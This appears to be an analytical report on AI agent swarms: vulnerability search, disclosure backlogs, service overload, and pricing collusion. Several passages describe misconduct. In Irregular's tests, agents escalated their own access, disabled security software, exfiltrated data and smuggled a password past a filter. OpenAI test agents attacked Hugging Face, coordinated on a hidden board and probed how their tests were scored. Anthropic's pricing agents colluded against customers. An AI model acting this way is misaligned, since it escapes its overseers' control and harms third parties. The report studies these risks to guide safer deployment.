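Researchers at Google built a team of agents with fixed roles that beat single agents at finding software flaws (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026, *Co-RedTeam*). An orchestrator runs the search, an analysis agent proposes possible flaws, a critique agent challenges them, and further agents try to exploit the remaining ones on an isolated machine. On the detection tasks of BountyBench, a test that uses real software flaws, the team found 20% with Gemini 3 Pro, while two single-agent systems using the same model found 5% each. All the scores are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that there were about 40 tasks and that the team found eight flaws while the single-agent systems found two each. The other systems ran in their original configurations, so they may have used fewer tokens.

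Having several agents was not enough. VulTrail, a system in which agents argue about the code as if in court, found none of the flaws with any of the three Gemini models. He et al. also removed parts of their own team one at a time, using the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without the critique agent, detection fell from 12.5% to 10%, a difference of about one flaw. Without the ability to run code, it fell to zero. If that holds more widely, a company should make sure its agents can test suspected flaws before it works on how they review one another.

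False reports were a serious problem even for this team. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, only about one in seven of its findings was correct by the benchmark's standard, compared with about one in forty for the best single agent. Models have improved since then, but a company that runs an older or cheaper model to save money could still overwhelm its staff with false reports.

In a November 2026 test, *SwarmLeak* (Farajidizaji, Raina and colleagues, 2026) compared a swarm with a single agent at obtaining confidential information rather than finding software flaws. The single attacker poses as a colleague in a work chat and tries to get another agent to post confidential details, such as a patient's name, that it was told to keep private. In the swarm version, four attackers pose as different colleagues and plan together in a private channel. The single agent and the swarm each get 200,000 tokens in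 total per run, including the swarm's planning.

The swarm had no advantage against any of the five models that played the victim. The largest gap was on GPT-OSS 120B, which leaked at least one protected detail in 58.9% of runs against one attacker and 44.6% against four. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning leaked in nearly every run, but a single attacker got 85.4% of the protected details and the swarm got 68.1%. Whether a run ended in a leak depended far more on the victim model than on the number of attackers. Muse Glimmer 30B never leaked, while Nemotron leaked to a single attacker in 99.4% of runs.

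This is probably partly because the attackers had only one victim and one conversation, so there was no work to divide, and extra attackers used up the budget without reaching new targets. A codebase has thousands of files, and agents that share them out can avoid repeating each other's work. Farajidizaji and colleagues also tested only one swarm design, in which all four attackers followed the same strategy. A swarm whose members tried different tactics might have done better.

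Neither study replicates Anthropic's set-up, but both are consistent with a cautious reading of its results. Coordination helps when a task splits into parts or when agents do different jobs. A company that wants to know whether its swarm is worth the money should compare it with single agents that have the same budget and freedom to search.

### From a finding to a fix

After a flaw is found, someone has to triage it, which means reproducing the problem, deciding whether it is really a security flaw and judging how serious it is. Then someone has to write, test and release a fix, and users have to install it.

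The most detailed public record of these steps comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started on 7 April 2026. The project gives selected companies and open-source groups access to Mythos to search important software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also searches open-source software and publishes running totals of what it finds. These searches use independent agents, so the totals don't measure whether swarms are effective, but any vulnerabilities a swarm found would have to go through the same steps.

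Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities on its public dashboard as of 2 November. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about 17%, and confirmed 6,009 as valid. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after open-source projects. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of these and released fixes for 629. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, preserved the dashboard's figures for 22 May, and Anthropic published the number of candidates in an update at about the same time.

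| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the backlog tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic's total of reports grew by about 21 a day and the number of patches by about three. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports arrived. The true backlog is somewhat smaller, because some reports are wrong and maintainers will decide not to fix others.

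VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes. That number rose by 15 between September and November, while Anthropic added almost 12,000 candidates. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains why VulnCheck's count is lower than Anthropic's 629. VulnCheck counted entries with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied. Anthropic's figure is the better measure of how many holes maintainers have closed, but it is still small compared with the number of findings.

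#### False reports and inflated severity

The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed as true positives, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines to include duplicates and flaws that the maintainers won't fix. The high rate therefore doesn't show how many of the reports were useful to maintainers, who gain nothing from reading a duplicate even when the flaw is real.

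In October, Anthropic started OSS Scanner, a free service that sends AI-written reports, without human review, to maintainers who sign up. Penetration testers, who look for flaws by attacking software with permission, checked 97 serious findings from an early version. According to Help Net Security, 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine but already known or reported, and one was invalid.

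The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a much worse experience. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) says that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had published by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low severity, and nine still awaited a decision, according to VulnCheck. The maintainers had therefore rejected about three quarters of the published reports they had decided on.

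One invalid finding in 97 is hard to reconcile with 19 in 25. The penetration testers looked at 48 projects, and new flaws may be unusually hard to find in curl. Different people also judged the two sets of findings. An outside firm can confirm that a bug exists, but maintainers know whether an attacker could realistically reach it. For a company, the judgment of the people who own the code matters more.

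Models also tend to overrate the severity of flaws. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated as high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real, but agreed that the severity was high or critical for only 62.4%. VulnCheck reported a larger gap, according to KIberblick. Claude gave one of the top two ratings to 91.5% of findings, while maintainers did so for 51.3%. Staff can't use the ratings to decide what to fix first if nearly every flaw is rated as urgent, so a company should have someone who knows the system rate the flaws again.

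#### Duplicates

Agents on the same model tend to find the same flaws, so running many of them predictably produces duplicates. In the dashboard's November update, Anthropic lowered its total of findings reported to maintainers because many repeated its other findings. In October, Infosecurity Magazine had put the number of unreviewed reports sent to maintainers at nearly 5,000. By 2 November, Anthropic counted 3,225 sent without outside review. The drop suggests that about a third of the October total were repeats or were later withdrawn.

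The arbiter in the 45-agent experiment was there partly to catch such repeats. This is sensible because it takes much less work for an agent to compare two reports than for an engineer to investigate both. The comparison has to include reports from earlier runs too, because a new run of the same model will probably rediscover any vulnerabilities that remain unfixed.

#### Disclosure

A company that searches its own systems will also find flaws in software that belongs to others, because most programs contain open-source parts. Companies normally tell the maintainers privately and give them time to release a fix before publishing the details. Anthropic usually allows 90 days. The unreviewed reports from OSS Scanner have no such deadline, though one may begin if Anthropic later validates the finding. For closed-source software, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered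 vulnerabilities* (2026) covers only research that Anthropic is authorised to do, and other companies need permission too.

Until a fix is out, the list of findings would be valuable to an attacker. In a swarm, the forum where the agents discuss their findings also contains this information, so the company should guard it as carefully as the final reports. The danger continues after a patch is released, because users may take months to install it and attackers can study it to learn what was wrong.

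So far, attackers seem to have made little use of the flaws that Anthropic has published. VulnCheck linked 442 entries in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. This is reassuring, but the count excludes the thousands of findings that remain unpublished.

#### More flaws than staff can fix

Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step" and says it has confirmed many flaws that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report. Some maintainers have asked it to slow down. By late October, curl was receiving so many reports from all sources that it began requiring people to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly instead of privately.

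Mozilla's 271 fixes show that an organisation with enough engineers can keep up. Techzine puts the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. As a rough illustration, suppose one company had to fix all 266 of the swarm's finds, and all were serious. If its engineers could work on ten flaws at a time, they would need about a year, while the swarm could keep finding more at the same steady rate.

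A company is therefore better off deciding how many findings its staff can handle before it decides how many agents to run. KIberblick's publisher runs a small AI search in which someone checks every finding and attaches proof before a maintainer sees it. The search has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The publisher has an interest in advertising this record, and a small search can pick easier cases, but 80% is much higher than 12%. Unfixed findings have some value, since a company can isolate or switch off a vulnerable system while it waits for a patch.

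Companies that never run such a search will still have extra patches to install. IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) reported that the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, warned in April that patches for AI-discovered flaws would probably overwhelm security teams.

### When agents search their own surroundings

An agent that can find flaws in a customer's code can also find them in the systems around it. In March 2026, the security laboratory Irregular tested what agents do when something blocks an ordinary office task. TechRadar's *'No one asked them to'* describes a simulated company in which agents looked up documents, maintained backups and drafted social media posts. Their instructions didn't mention hacking, but in several runs agents searched for vulnerabilities, gave themselves greater access, switched off security software or moved confidential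 information out of the company. Two agents worked together to get a password past a filter meant to stop it.

The researchers blamed several conditions common in real deployments. The agents could run commands, and many of their prompts encouraged them to persist after an error. Agents working together also pushed one another towards workarounds. TechRadar doesn't report how many runs went well.

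In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on real systems at Hugging Face. Anderson thinks the agents mostly sought one another out after getting stuck on their hacking tests. They shared methods that had worked on a hidden message board, which may have let some agents succeed where they would have failed alone. Farajidizaji and colleagues, drawing on OpenAI's investigation, report that the agents also delegated work to one another. The attackers gained access to a limited set of Hugging Face's private datasets.

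Anderson describes the agents' aim as getting the answers to their own tests. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its August investigation that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, and that stealing the answers was a lesser goal.

OpenAI was slow to notice. It cleared the original message board without realising what it was, and the agents later set up another. By OpenAI's account, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI didn't establish that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

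An ordinary company that uses agents to answer customers or write reports would normally keep the monitoring and refusals that OpenAI had reduced for these tests, so the incident isn't a reliable forecast of how that company's agents would behave. Irregular's tests are closer to such a company's situation, and they are reason enough to limit what its agents can access.

A company that uses a swarm to search for vulnerabilities takes a greater risk, because it tells its agents to look for flaws and needs a model that doesn't refuse too often. Anthropic already lets vetted security professionals use its models without certain safeguards against hacking, according to Techzine. A company that uses models this way recreates some of the conditions under which OpenAI's agents escaped. It should leave the monitoring on and run the swarm on machines that can't reach its other systems or the open internet.

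## Overloading queues, repositories and reviewers

Agents that share a limited service have to wait for one another, which agents searching for vulnerabilities rarely have to do. Each request leaves less of the service for the other agents, and a swarm can send so many requests that the service gets little useful work done. This can happen to a computer system, a code repository or the people who review code.

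### The job-queue experiment

In one of its August 2026 experiments, Anthropic had agents manage job queues (waiting lists for work) on a system with limited bandwidth. Agents submitted jobs, and the system accepted each one when it had room. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they couldn't agree to take turns. They soon set up daemons (programs that run in the background) that polled the system, or asked whether it was ready, 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117, about one in 20,500.

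Anthropic does not say how many agents took part or how long the run lasted, but a small group could have sent the 2.4 million requests. Ten agents that each poll 30 times a second would take about 2.2 hours, and eighty would take about 17 minutes.

The agents could send this many requests only because they wrote programs to do it. A model usually needs at least a second or so to write a command, so it could not poll 30 times a second by itself. Once an agent has started a daemon, the polling continues without using more tokens. Capping agents' token budgets would therefore not prevent a flood like this, and monitoring only token use would not reveal it.

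Most of the requests were presumably repeats for the same jobs, so an individual job had a much better chance of being accepted than one in 20,500. Anthropic also doesn't say how many jobs the system could have accepted if the agents had taken turns. If the number is about 120, the flood wasted requests but held up little work, whereas if it is several thousand, the flood stopped nearly all the work.

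### Why each agent polls faster

Economists call this a commons problem. Each user of a shared resource gains by taking more of it, but all users share the resulting harm. The following example uses invented numbers to show how this works in a job queue.

Suppose a server needs half a second to run a job and 0.002 seconds to check a request, whether or not it accepts the request. It picks requests at random, so an agent that sends a third of the requests gets a third of the jobs. If the agents together send R requests a second, the server spends 0.002R of each second on checking and has the rest for jobs:

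Jobs per second = (1 − 0.002R) / 0.5

Ten agents have more jobs than the server can run. The table gives the number of jobs each agent completes per minute.

| | One agent | Each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| All ten poll once a second | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| One polls 30 times a second, the others once | 85 | 2.8 |
| All ten poll 30 times a second | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| One polls once a second, the others 30 times | 0.2 | 6.1 |

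An agent that speeds up while the others stay slow completes seven times as many jobs. When all ten speed up, each completes less than half as many as when all were slow, because the server spends 60% of its time checking requests. If only one agent then slows down, it completes almost none. This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players, and copies of one model are likely to respond to it in the same way at the same time.

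### Retry storms

A service can also collapse even when no agent is trying to get ahead of the others. Most programs resend a request if it fails. When a service has a brief fault, these repeated requests arrive on top of the normal ones and cause more failures, which lead to more repeats, a cycle engineers call a retry storm.

If a program retries up to n times and each attempt fails with probability f, the average number of attempts per request is:

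Attempts = 1 + f + f² + … + fⁿ

With three retries, the load almost doubles when half of all attempts fail and quadruples when every attempt fails. Retries at different levels multiply. If an agent retries a step three times, its scaffold retries each command three times, and the command retries its request to the server three times, one request can become 64 (4 × 4 × 4).

GitHub, the largest host of code repositories, had an outage of nearly eight hours on 17 August 2026. According to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026), traffic reached a new peak and an important component in one data center failed to scale with it. Errors in Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, then set off a retry storm, a loop in which client programs kept repeating their requests. Engineers had to stop the loop before they could safely restore traffic.

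Eleven days earlier, a similar problem had slowed the recovery from another outage. GitHub's availability report for August (GitHub, 2026) explains that a bug gave runners, the programs that carry out automated jobs, work that was no longer valid. The runners kept retrying those jobs instead of starting valid ones, which added to the backlog.

Both loops came from bugs in conventional software, so a retry storm doesn't require AI. But agents make retry storms harder to prevent, because a stuck agent can write a new retry loop that nobody at the company knows about.

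### Rate limits, notifications and random delays

Engineers have several standard remedies for overload, and each fixes a different part of it.

A rate limit caps how many requests one user or agent may send in a given time. In the example above, a limit of one request a second would return all ten agents to 11.8 jobs a minute, because none could gain by polling faster. But the total load still grows with the swarm. Three hundred agents sending one request a second create the same load as ten agents sending 30 a second. A company therefore needs a limit for the whole swarm as well as for each agent. It also has to stop agents from opening extra accounts, because each account would have its own limit.

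Agents have no reason to poll if the queue stores each job once and notifies the agent when its turn comes. This would probably have been the best fix for Anthropic's queue. However, the system's owner has to make the change, so a company can't do this for a service that belongs to someone else.

Admission control means that a system accepts only as much work as it can finish and rejects the rest before starting it. This protects jobs that are already running. It works best when it is automatic. On 26 August, a burst of events overloaded a database behind GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running tests and other automated jobs. GitHub had no automatic way to reduce the incoming load, so engineers had to do it by hand. Their first limits were slightly too high to protect the database fully, and the incident lasted almost three hours. GitHub now plans to automate this step.

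Backoff makes a program wait longer after each failure. The usual version includes a random delay:

Wait after k failures = a random time between 0 and the smaller of (cap) and (base × 2ᵏ)

With a base of one second and a cap of 60 seconds, an agent waits at most 2 seconds after one failure, 8 after three, 32 after five and 60 after six or more. The doubling reduces the load while a problem persists, and the cap ensures that agents return fairly soon after it ends.

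Random delays matter most when many agents retry at the same time. Suppose 1,000 agents receive an error at the same instant from a server that can handle 50 requests a second. If they all wait exactly 2 seconds, they return together and nearly all fail again. Doubling the wait spaces out these waves but barely shrinks them. If each agent instead picks a random moment within a 32-second window, the server receives about 31 requests a second and can answer them all. The delay should come from a random-number generator in the scaffold, because copies of one model that choose their own "random" delays may well choose the same one.

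However, backoff only works if the agents use it. An agent that ignores it gets ahead of those that wait, as in the last row of the table. GitHub can avoid this problem inside its own systems, where it is now applying the same retry limits and variable timeouts to every service. A company whose agents write their own code has less control. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, a blog post about Anthropic's experiments, therefore argues that request quotas and backoff should be built into the system rather than left to the agents' self-discipline.

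### Whether agents can agree on their own rules

Anthropic suggests another remedy, a central forum where agents can agree on best practices and protocols. In the example, an agreement to poll once a second would more than double what each agent gets. A forum might also help with problems that the system's designers didn't foresee and so haven't set limits for.

Anthropic cautions that the success of using a forum to agree on limits for a job queue would depend on the agents' prompts and motivations and on how readily the underlying model collaborates. It gives no figures for this setup. Agents would still have an incentive to break an agreement, and in Anthropic's prisoner's dilemma they all defected even though they could talk. It might be more reliable to let the agents propose a limit and have the system enforce it.

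More capable models could reduce congestion by suggesting a schedule, or worsen it by writing faster pollers. Anthropic doesn't break down the queue results by model, so they don't show which effect is more likely. Its game-building experiment did compare models, but the results were mixed.

### Eighty agents in one repository

In that experiment, each of the 10 to 80 agents had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and a code repository for twelve hours. Anthropic ran it with five of its six models, leaving out Mythos 5.

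A repository can become congested even when its servers have plenty of capacity. An agent writes its pull request against the code as it stood when the agent began. If another agent's change to the same lines goes in first, the two changes conflict, and someone has to reconcile them before the later one can merge. The more pull requests are open, the more likely this becomes. If any two of them conflict with probability q, the chance that one pull request conflicts with none of the other n − 1 is:

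(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹

Suppose q is 2% and each agent has one pull request open. About 83% of the pull requests would have no conflict in a swarm of 10, but only about 20% would in a swarm of 80.

Anthropic saw a decline of this kind. The share of pull requests that merged fell as the swarms grew, steeply so for the two oldest models. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few merged. The pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Each agent opened only about one pull request an hour, but the repository received more than one a minute.

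The newer models merged most of the pull requests they opened. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents did so mainly by avoiding one another's files. Anthropic measured the overlap between agents with a code-sharing score. It takes the proportion of each of an agent's files that other agents wrote, then averages these proportions, weighting each file by the proportion the agent wrote itself. An agent that never works on a shared file scores zero. If an agent wrote 90% of one file and 30% of another, and other agents wrote the rest, its score is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.25.

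Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing. Anthropic describes code sharing as low for every model in its chart, so the difference shouldn't be overstated, but it suggests that agents can learn to work on the same files without blocking one another.

Working in separate files can be a reasonable strategy. Human teams divide code this way too, and it may suit a company whose project splits into independent parts. It works less well for a game, where the map, the characters and the combat have to fit together.

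The instructions made little difference. One prompt told the agents to form teams and work together, and another specified types of team, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. A third appointed one agent as chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* plausibly suggests that the third prompt had little effect because the chief executive had no power to cancel another agent's work.

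All the swarms produced bad games, with confusing interfaces and steep learning curves. A high merge rate is therefore weak evidence that the merged code was good. People have to look at the work to judge its quality, and they can do so only so quickly.

### Human reviewers

In most companies, a colleague reviews a developer's change before it merges. If ten reviewers each check eight pull requests a day, they get through 80 a day, which is roughly how many the swarms on the two oldest models opened in an hour.

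Review was already a bottleneck for open-source projects before swarms became common. In February 2026, according to @IT's *AIは企業が使うOSSを救うのか、壊すのか？* (2026), GitHub compared the stream of low-quality AI contributions to a denial-of-service attack on human attention. A denial-of-service attack floods a server with so many requests that it can't respond to its real users.

A company can respond to more code by reviewing faster, letting the queue grow or reviewing less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tracked one company after it introduced a "2x mandate" for its developers. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, so the company kept pace mostly by letting more pull requests skip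 human review.

Pull requests per developer rose over roughly the same period. For every 100 before the change, there were about 180 after it, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 58.

It is less clear whether this did any harm. Reverts, which undo a change after it has merged, rose only 1.4 times per developer, so the share of changes reverted fell by about a fifth. That is mildly reassuring, but fewer people were looking for mistakes, and reverts include only those that somebody noticed and chose to undo.

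Changes written by AI also took about 22% longer from start to finish than comparable changes by the same developer in the same month. The AI-written changes may have been harder in ways the study couldn't measure.

Using AI to review code doesn't seem to relieve the pressure much. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, a November 2026 survey of developers, tested whether people who used AI for review, or saw its comments on pull requests, had less difficulty with the volume of reviews. It found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the problem. The comparison can't rule out some benefit, because interviews suggested that developers turn to AI review when they already have too much to check.

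Pull requests from people who run many agents, or "fleet operators", get the least human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in open-source AI repositories. The share of fleet operators' pull requests reviewed by someone other than the author fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Across all contributors, AI-assisted pull requests typically had a review rate about 8 percentage points lower than others, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very prolific people may account for most of it.

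Admission control would work here too. A company can limit how many unreviewed pull requests each agent may have open, so that the agent has to stop or help finish existing work before starting more. Smaller changes also help. GitHub has begun to offer "stacked" pull requests, which split a large change into a series that a reviewer can check one at a time. But a company that keeps adding agents without adding reviewers will still have to decide which changes can go unreviewed.

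### Load on GitHub

GitHub provides the best field evidence on how much load agents add, because much of the software industry uses it and it has published figures. In October 2025 it began work to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026 it had concluded that it needed to plan for 30 times its scale at the time, and it named the rapid growth of agentic software development as the main reason (GitHub, 2026).

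Monthly commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion in August and 7.4 billion in September (Tom's Hardware, *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*, 2026). The September jump is so steep that a change in what GitHub counted may explain part of it.

The share of GitHub pull requests started by agents also rose from 17% in March to over 40% in September, when agents started 110 million, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), a Japanese account of GitHub's annual report. In September, 90% of agents' pull requests merged within two weeks, compared with about 86% of the rest. This is very different from the hundreds of abandoned pull requests in Anthropic's experiment, probably because many developers on GitHub are merging their own agents' work into their own repositories. The high merge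 rate may also reflect light review.

Each change creates much more work than storing a few lines of text. *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* (Kumari, 2026) explains that a single push, which uploads new commits, can make automated testing and scanning systems read the code thousands of times. GitHub Actions ran 3.26 billion times in September, more than four times as often as a year earlier. To keep up, GitHub added 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage in 2026. A company that runs a swarm on its own servers should expect the same multiplication of work on a smaller scale and budget for the tests as well as the agents.

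Some companies now sell ways around the bottleneck. *Former GitHub CEO Unveils Distributed Git Network Built for AI Coding Agents* describes Entire, a start-up that keeps copies of repositories in several regions so that agents can read from a nearby one. Entire says this reduces delays and avoids rate limits. The copies should help with reading, but they would not have prevented the conflicts in Anthropic's experiment, because agents still have to merge their changes into one agreed version.

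### Which outages agents caused

GitHub's outages on 6 and 17 August are the closest thing to a documented case of agents causing an outage, but the link is indirect. GitHub says that both were capacity failures and that growth in commits explains the pressure on its systems. Agents probably contributed, since GitHub had already named them as the main driver of growth. But GitHub blames its own failure to add capacity in time and does not attribute either outage to a particular swarm.

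Other incidents at GitHub had different or uncertain causes. A search system failed on 27 April, probably because of an attack by a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In June, an unusual pattern of traffic overloaded several services until engineers blocked it. GitHub (2026) responded partly by reconsidering how it routes requests to pages that both signed-out visitors and automated workflows use. This response hints that automation was involved but doesn't establish that AI agents were.

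There is much less evidence for claims that AI caused the outages of November 2026. Microsoft's email and office services failed around the world on 12 November. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights from taking off across the United States, and on 16 November a fault at JPMorgan Chase delayed payments. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) traces some of the speculation to Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security Secretary, who told Fox News that an unnamed technology contact thought superintelligence could be responsible. Mullin described the incidents as unrelated.

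Microsoft said its outage had nothing to do with AI agents, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). Its preliminary report blamed a software defect from July, which came to light when a routine operation increased traffic while about 14% of server capacity was unavailable. As servers failed, their traffic moved to the remaining ones and overloaded those too. The head of the FAA said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related" in the flight groundings, though investigators had not yet found the root cause.

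In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, said it was "statistically improbable" that so many critical systems had failed by pure coincidence and suggested a shared dependency such as AI. This is weak evidence of a common cause, because large systems fail regularly and, after two famous outages in two days, journalists report failures that they would otherwise have ignored. Herbert Lin of Stanford University thought a common cause very unlikely but said that nobody could rule it out.

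Senator Mark Warner proposed a less direct role for AI, arguing that it now finds vulnerabilities so quickly that companies and agencies have to install many patches at once, which strains their systems. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, also attributed the outages to organisations patching and upgrading old systems, though he did not blame AI. Warner's account fits the surge in reported flaws, but confirming it would require evidence that a rushed security patch caused at least one of the outages. Microsoft and the FAA did not mention such a patch in their explanations.

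In the FAA outage, the agency's old telecommunications equipment became unstable when it received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, or 200 to 250 a second. Ten of Anthropic's polling agents would send 300 job requests a second. A connection attempt and a job request don't place the same load on a system, but a company that lets agents use its older equipment should find out how many requests that equipment can handle and set the rate limit below that number before the agents start.

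## How pricing agents come to collude

Agents that set prices for rival sellers can help one another at their customers' expense by colluding. Sellers collude when they keep prices above the level that competition would produce. They may agree on a price openly, or keep prices high without communicating any agreement, which economists call tacit collusion.

### Why competition should push prices down to cost

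Economists often study pricing with a model called Bertrand competition, in which sellers of the same product compete only on price. Suppose five sellers each pay 10 per unit for a product. In each round, customers buy 100 units from the cheapest seller if its price is at most 15. Sellers tied for the lowest price split the sales equally.

If all five sellers charge 15, each sells 20 units and earns 100. A seller that drops its price to 14.99 takes all 100 sales and earns 499. The others earn nothing, so each has a reason to charge 14.98, and the cuts continue until the price reaches 10.01. Each seller then earns 0.20, and another cut would bring the price down to the cost of 10 and leave no profit.

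Two sellers are enough to produce this result. It is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no seller can earn more by changing only its own price. When products differ, some customers will pay extra for the one they prefer, so even sellers that compete hard charge more than cost. A price above cost therefore does not prove collusion, and anyone alleging collusion needs to estimate the competitive price in that market.

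### When collusion pays

In a repeated market, sellers can respond in later rounds to a rival that undercuts them. Suppose n sellers all charge the same high price and together earn a profit of π per round. If one undercuts that price, the others permanently drop theirs to cost. The discount factor, d, is the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1 and is low if sellers are impatient or expect the market to close soon.

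Value of colluding = π/n + dπ/n + d²π/n + … = π / [n(1 − d)]

Value of undercutting ≈ π

A seller that undercuts gets nearly the whole market's profit once and nothing afterwards. Colluding pays at least as well if π / [n(1 − d)] ≥ π, which simplifies to:

d ≥ 1 − 1/n

Each of the five sellers above earns 100 a round by colluding or almost 500 once by undercutting, so the threshold for d is 0.8. If d is 0.9, colluding is worth 1,000 in total, which is more than a seller could earn by undercutting. If d is 0.7, colluding is worth only 333, so undercutting earns more. The threshold is about 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight, because in a larger group each seller's share is smaller and an undercutter can take more from the others.

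The profit π cancels out, so the condition is the same for any price between 10 and 15. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the theory establishes which outcomes sellers could sustain but doesn't predict which one they will reach.

Sellers are usually patient enough to collude. A seller that changes its prices daily and discounts the future by 10% a year has a d of about 0.9997 per round. Sellers have more trouble settling on a price and noticing when someone cheats. If an undercutter can sell for k rounds before the others react, the condition for collusion becomes dᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. For five sellers with a d of 0.9, collusion survives a delay of two rounds but not three. Software that reads every rival's price in every round removes the delay, and agents that can send messages can also agree on a price.

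### Anthropic's pricing game

In Anthropic's version of Bertrand competition, three to eight agents bought goods at identical wholesale prices and resold them, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately, and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

In the first round, one agent pointed out that all of them paid 10 and wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". It also offered to coordinate which seller would cover which niche. This is a different form of collusion, in which sellers divide up the market to avoid competing on price.

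The channel made it easy to agree, but the agents still had a reason to undercut each other. According to the formula, collusion should be hardest to sustain with eight sellers, but Anthropic doesn't report results by group size or how long the agents kept to their price floors. Identical wholesale prices probably also helped the agents collude, since sellers with different costs may disagree about what to charge. Sharing a model probably helped too, although in Anthropic's prisoner's dilemma, acting alike led all the agents to defect.

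Anthropic then removed every direct communication channel. The agents could still see a public listings board, and they used it to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic also describes this as collusion.

### Collusion or ordinary price-following

Competition can also lead sellers to match prices. In the example above, five sellers that compete as hard as possible all end up at 10.01. A shop that lowers its price because the shop next door did so is following its rival, and customers benefit. Anthropic did not publish the prices from its game, so we can't tell whether the agents matched at a price like 10.01, which would mean they were competing, or at one like 15, which would mean they were not.

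However, price-following can itself keep prices high. Suppose every seller matches any cut within the same round. A seller that cuts its price from 15 to 14.99 still sells only 20 units, so it earns 99.80 instead of 100. No seller has a reason to cut, and the price stays at 15 without any agreement. Customers pay the same price as they would if the sellers had agreed on it, though the law may treat the two cases differently.

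Several kinds of data would help to tell the cases apart:

- **The response to a forced cut.** Researchers could make one agent lower its price for a round. If the others follow it down and everyone later returns to the old price, that looks like a punishment followed by a truce.
- **The response to a change in cost.** If the wholesale price rises from 10 to 12, a competitive price should rise by about 2, while sellers already charging the most that customers will pay can't raise theirs.
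- **A run without the listings board.** If prices fall when agents can't see one another's listings, the board was helping to hold them up.
- **The agents' written reasoning.** A note about avoiding a price war points to collusion, and a note about winning back customers points to competition.

Researchers have done several of these tests on other pricing agents.

### From learning algorithms to language models

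The first experiments used simpler software. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues had sellers set prices with Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions, records the profit each led to in each situation, and gradually comes to favour the most profitable. After enough training, the programs kept prices above the competitive level without being instructed to. When one seller cut its price, its rivals cut theirs too, then gradually raised them again over several rounds.

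According to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), economists doubted that pricing programs would collude in real markets because the programs needed long and costly training and competitors could easily exploit them.

Pricing agents that use other learning methods usually end up competing. Bichler and colleagues tested seven of these methods in every pairing, in a market where the cheapest seller takes all the customers. After 10 million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached competitive prices. But when both sellers used a method called UCB, prices stayed near the ceiling. Pairs of programs that learned only from their own results typically needed about 600,000 rounds to settle, which would take 68 years if they changed prices once an hour.

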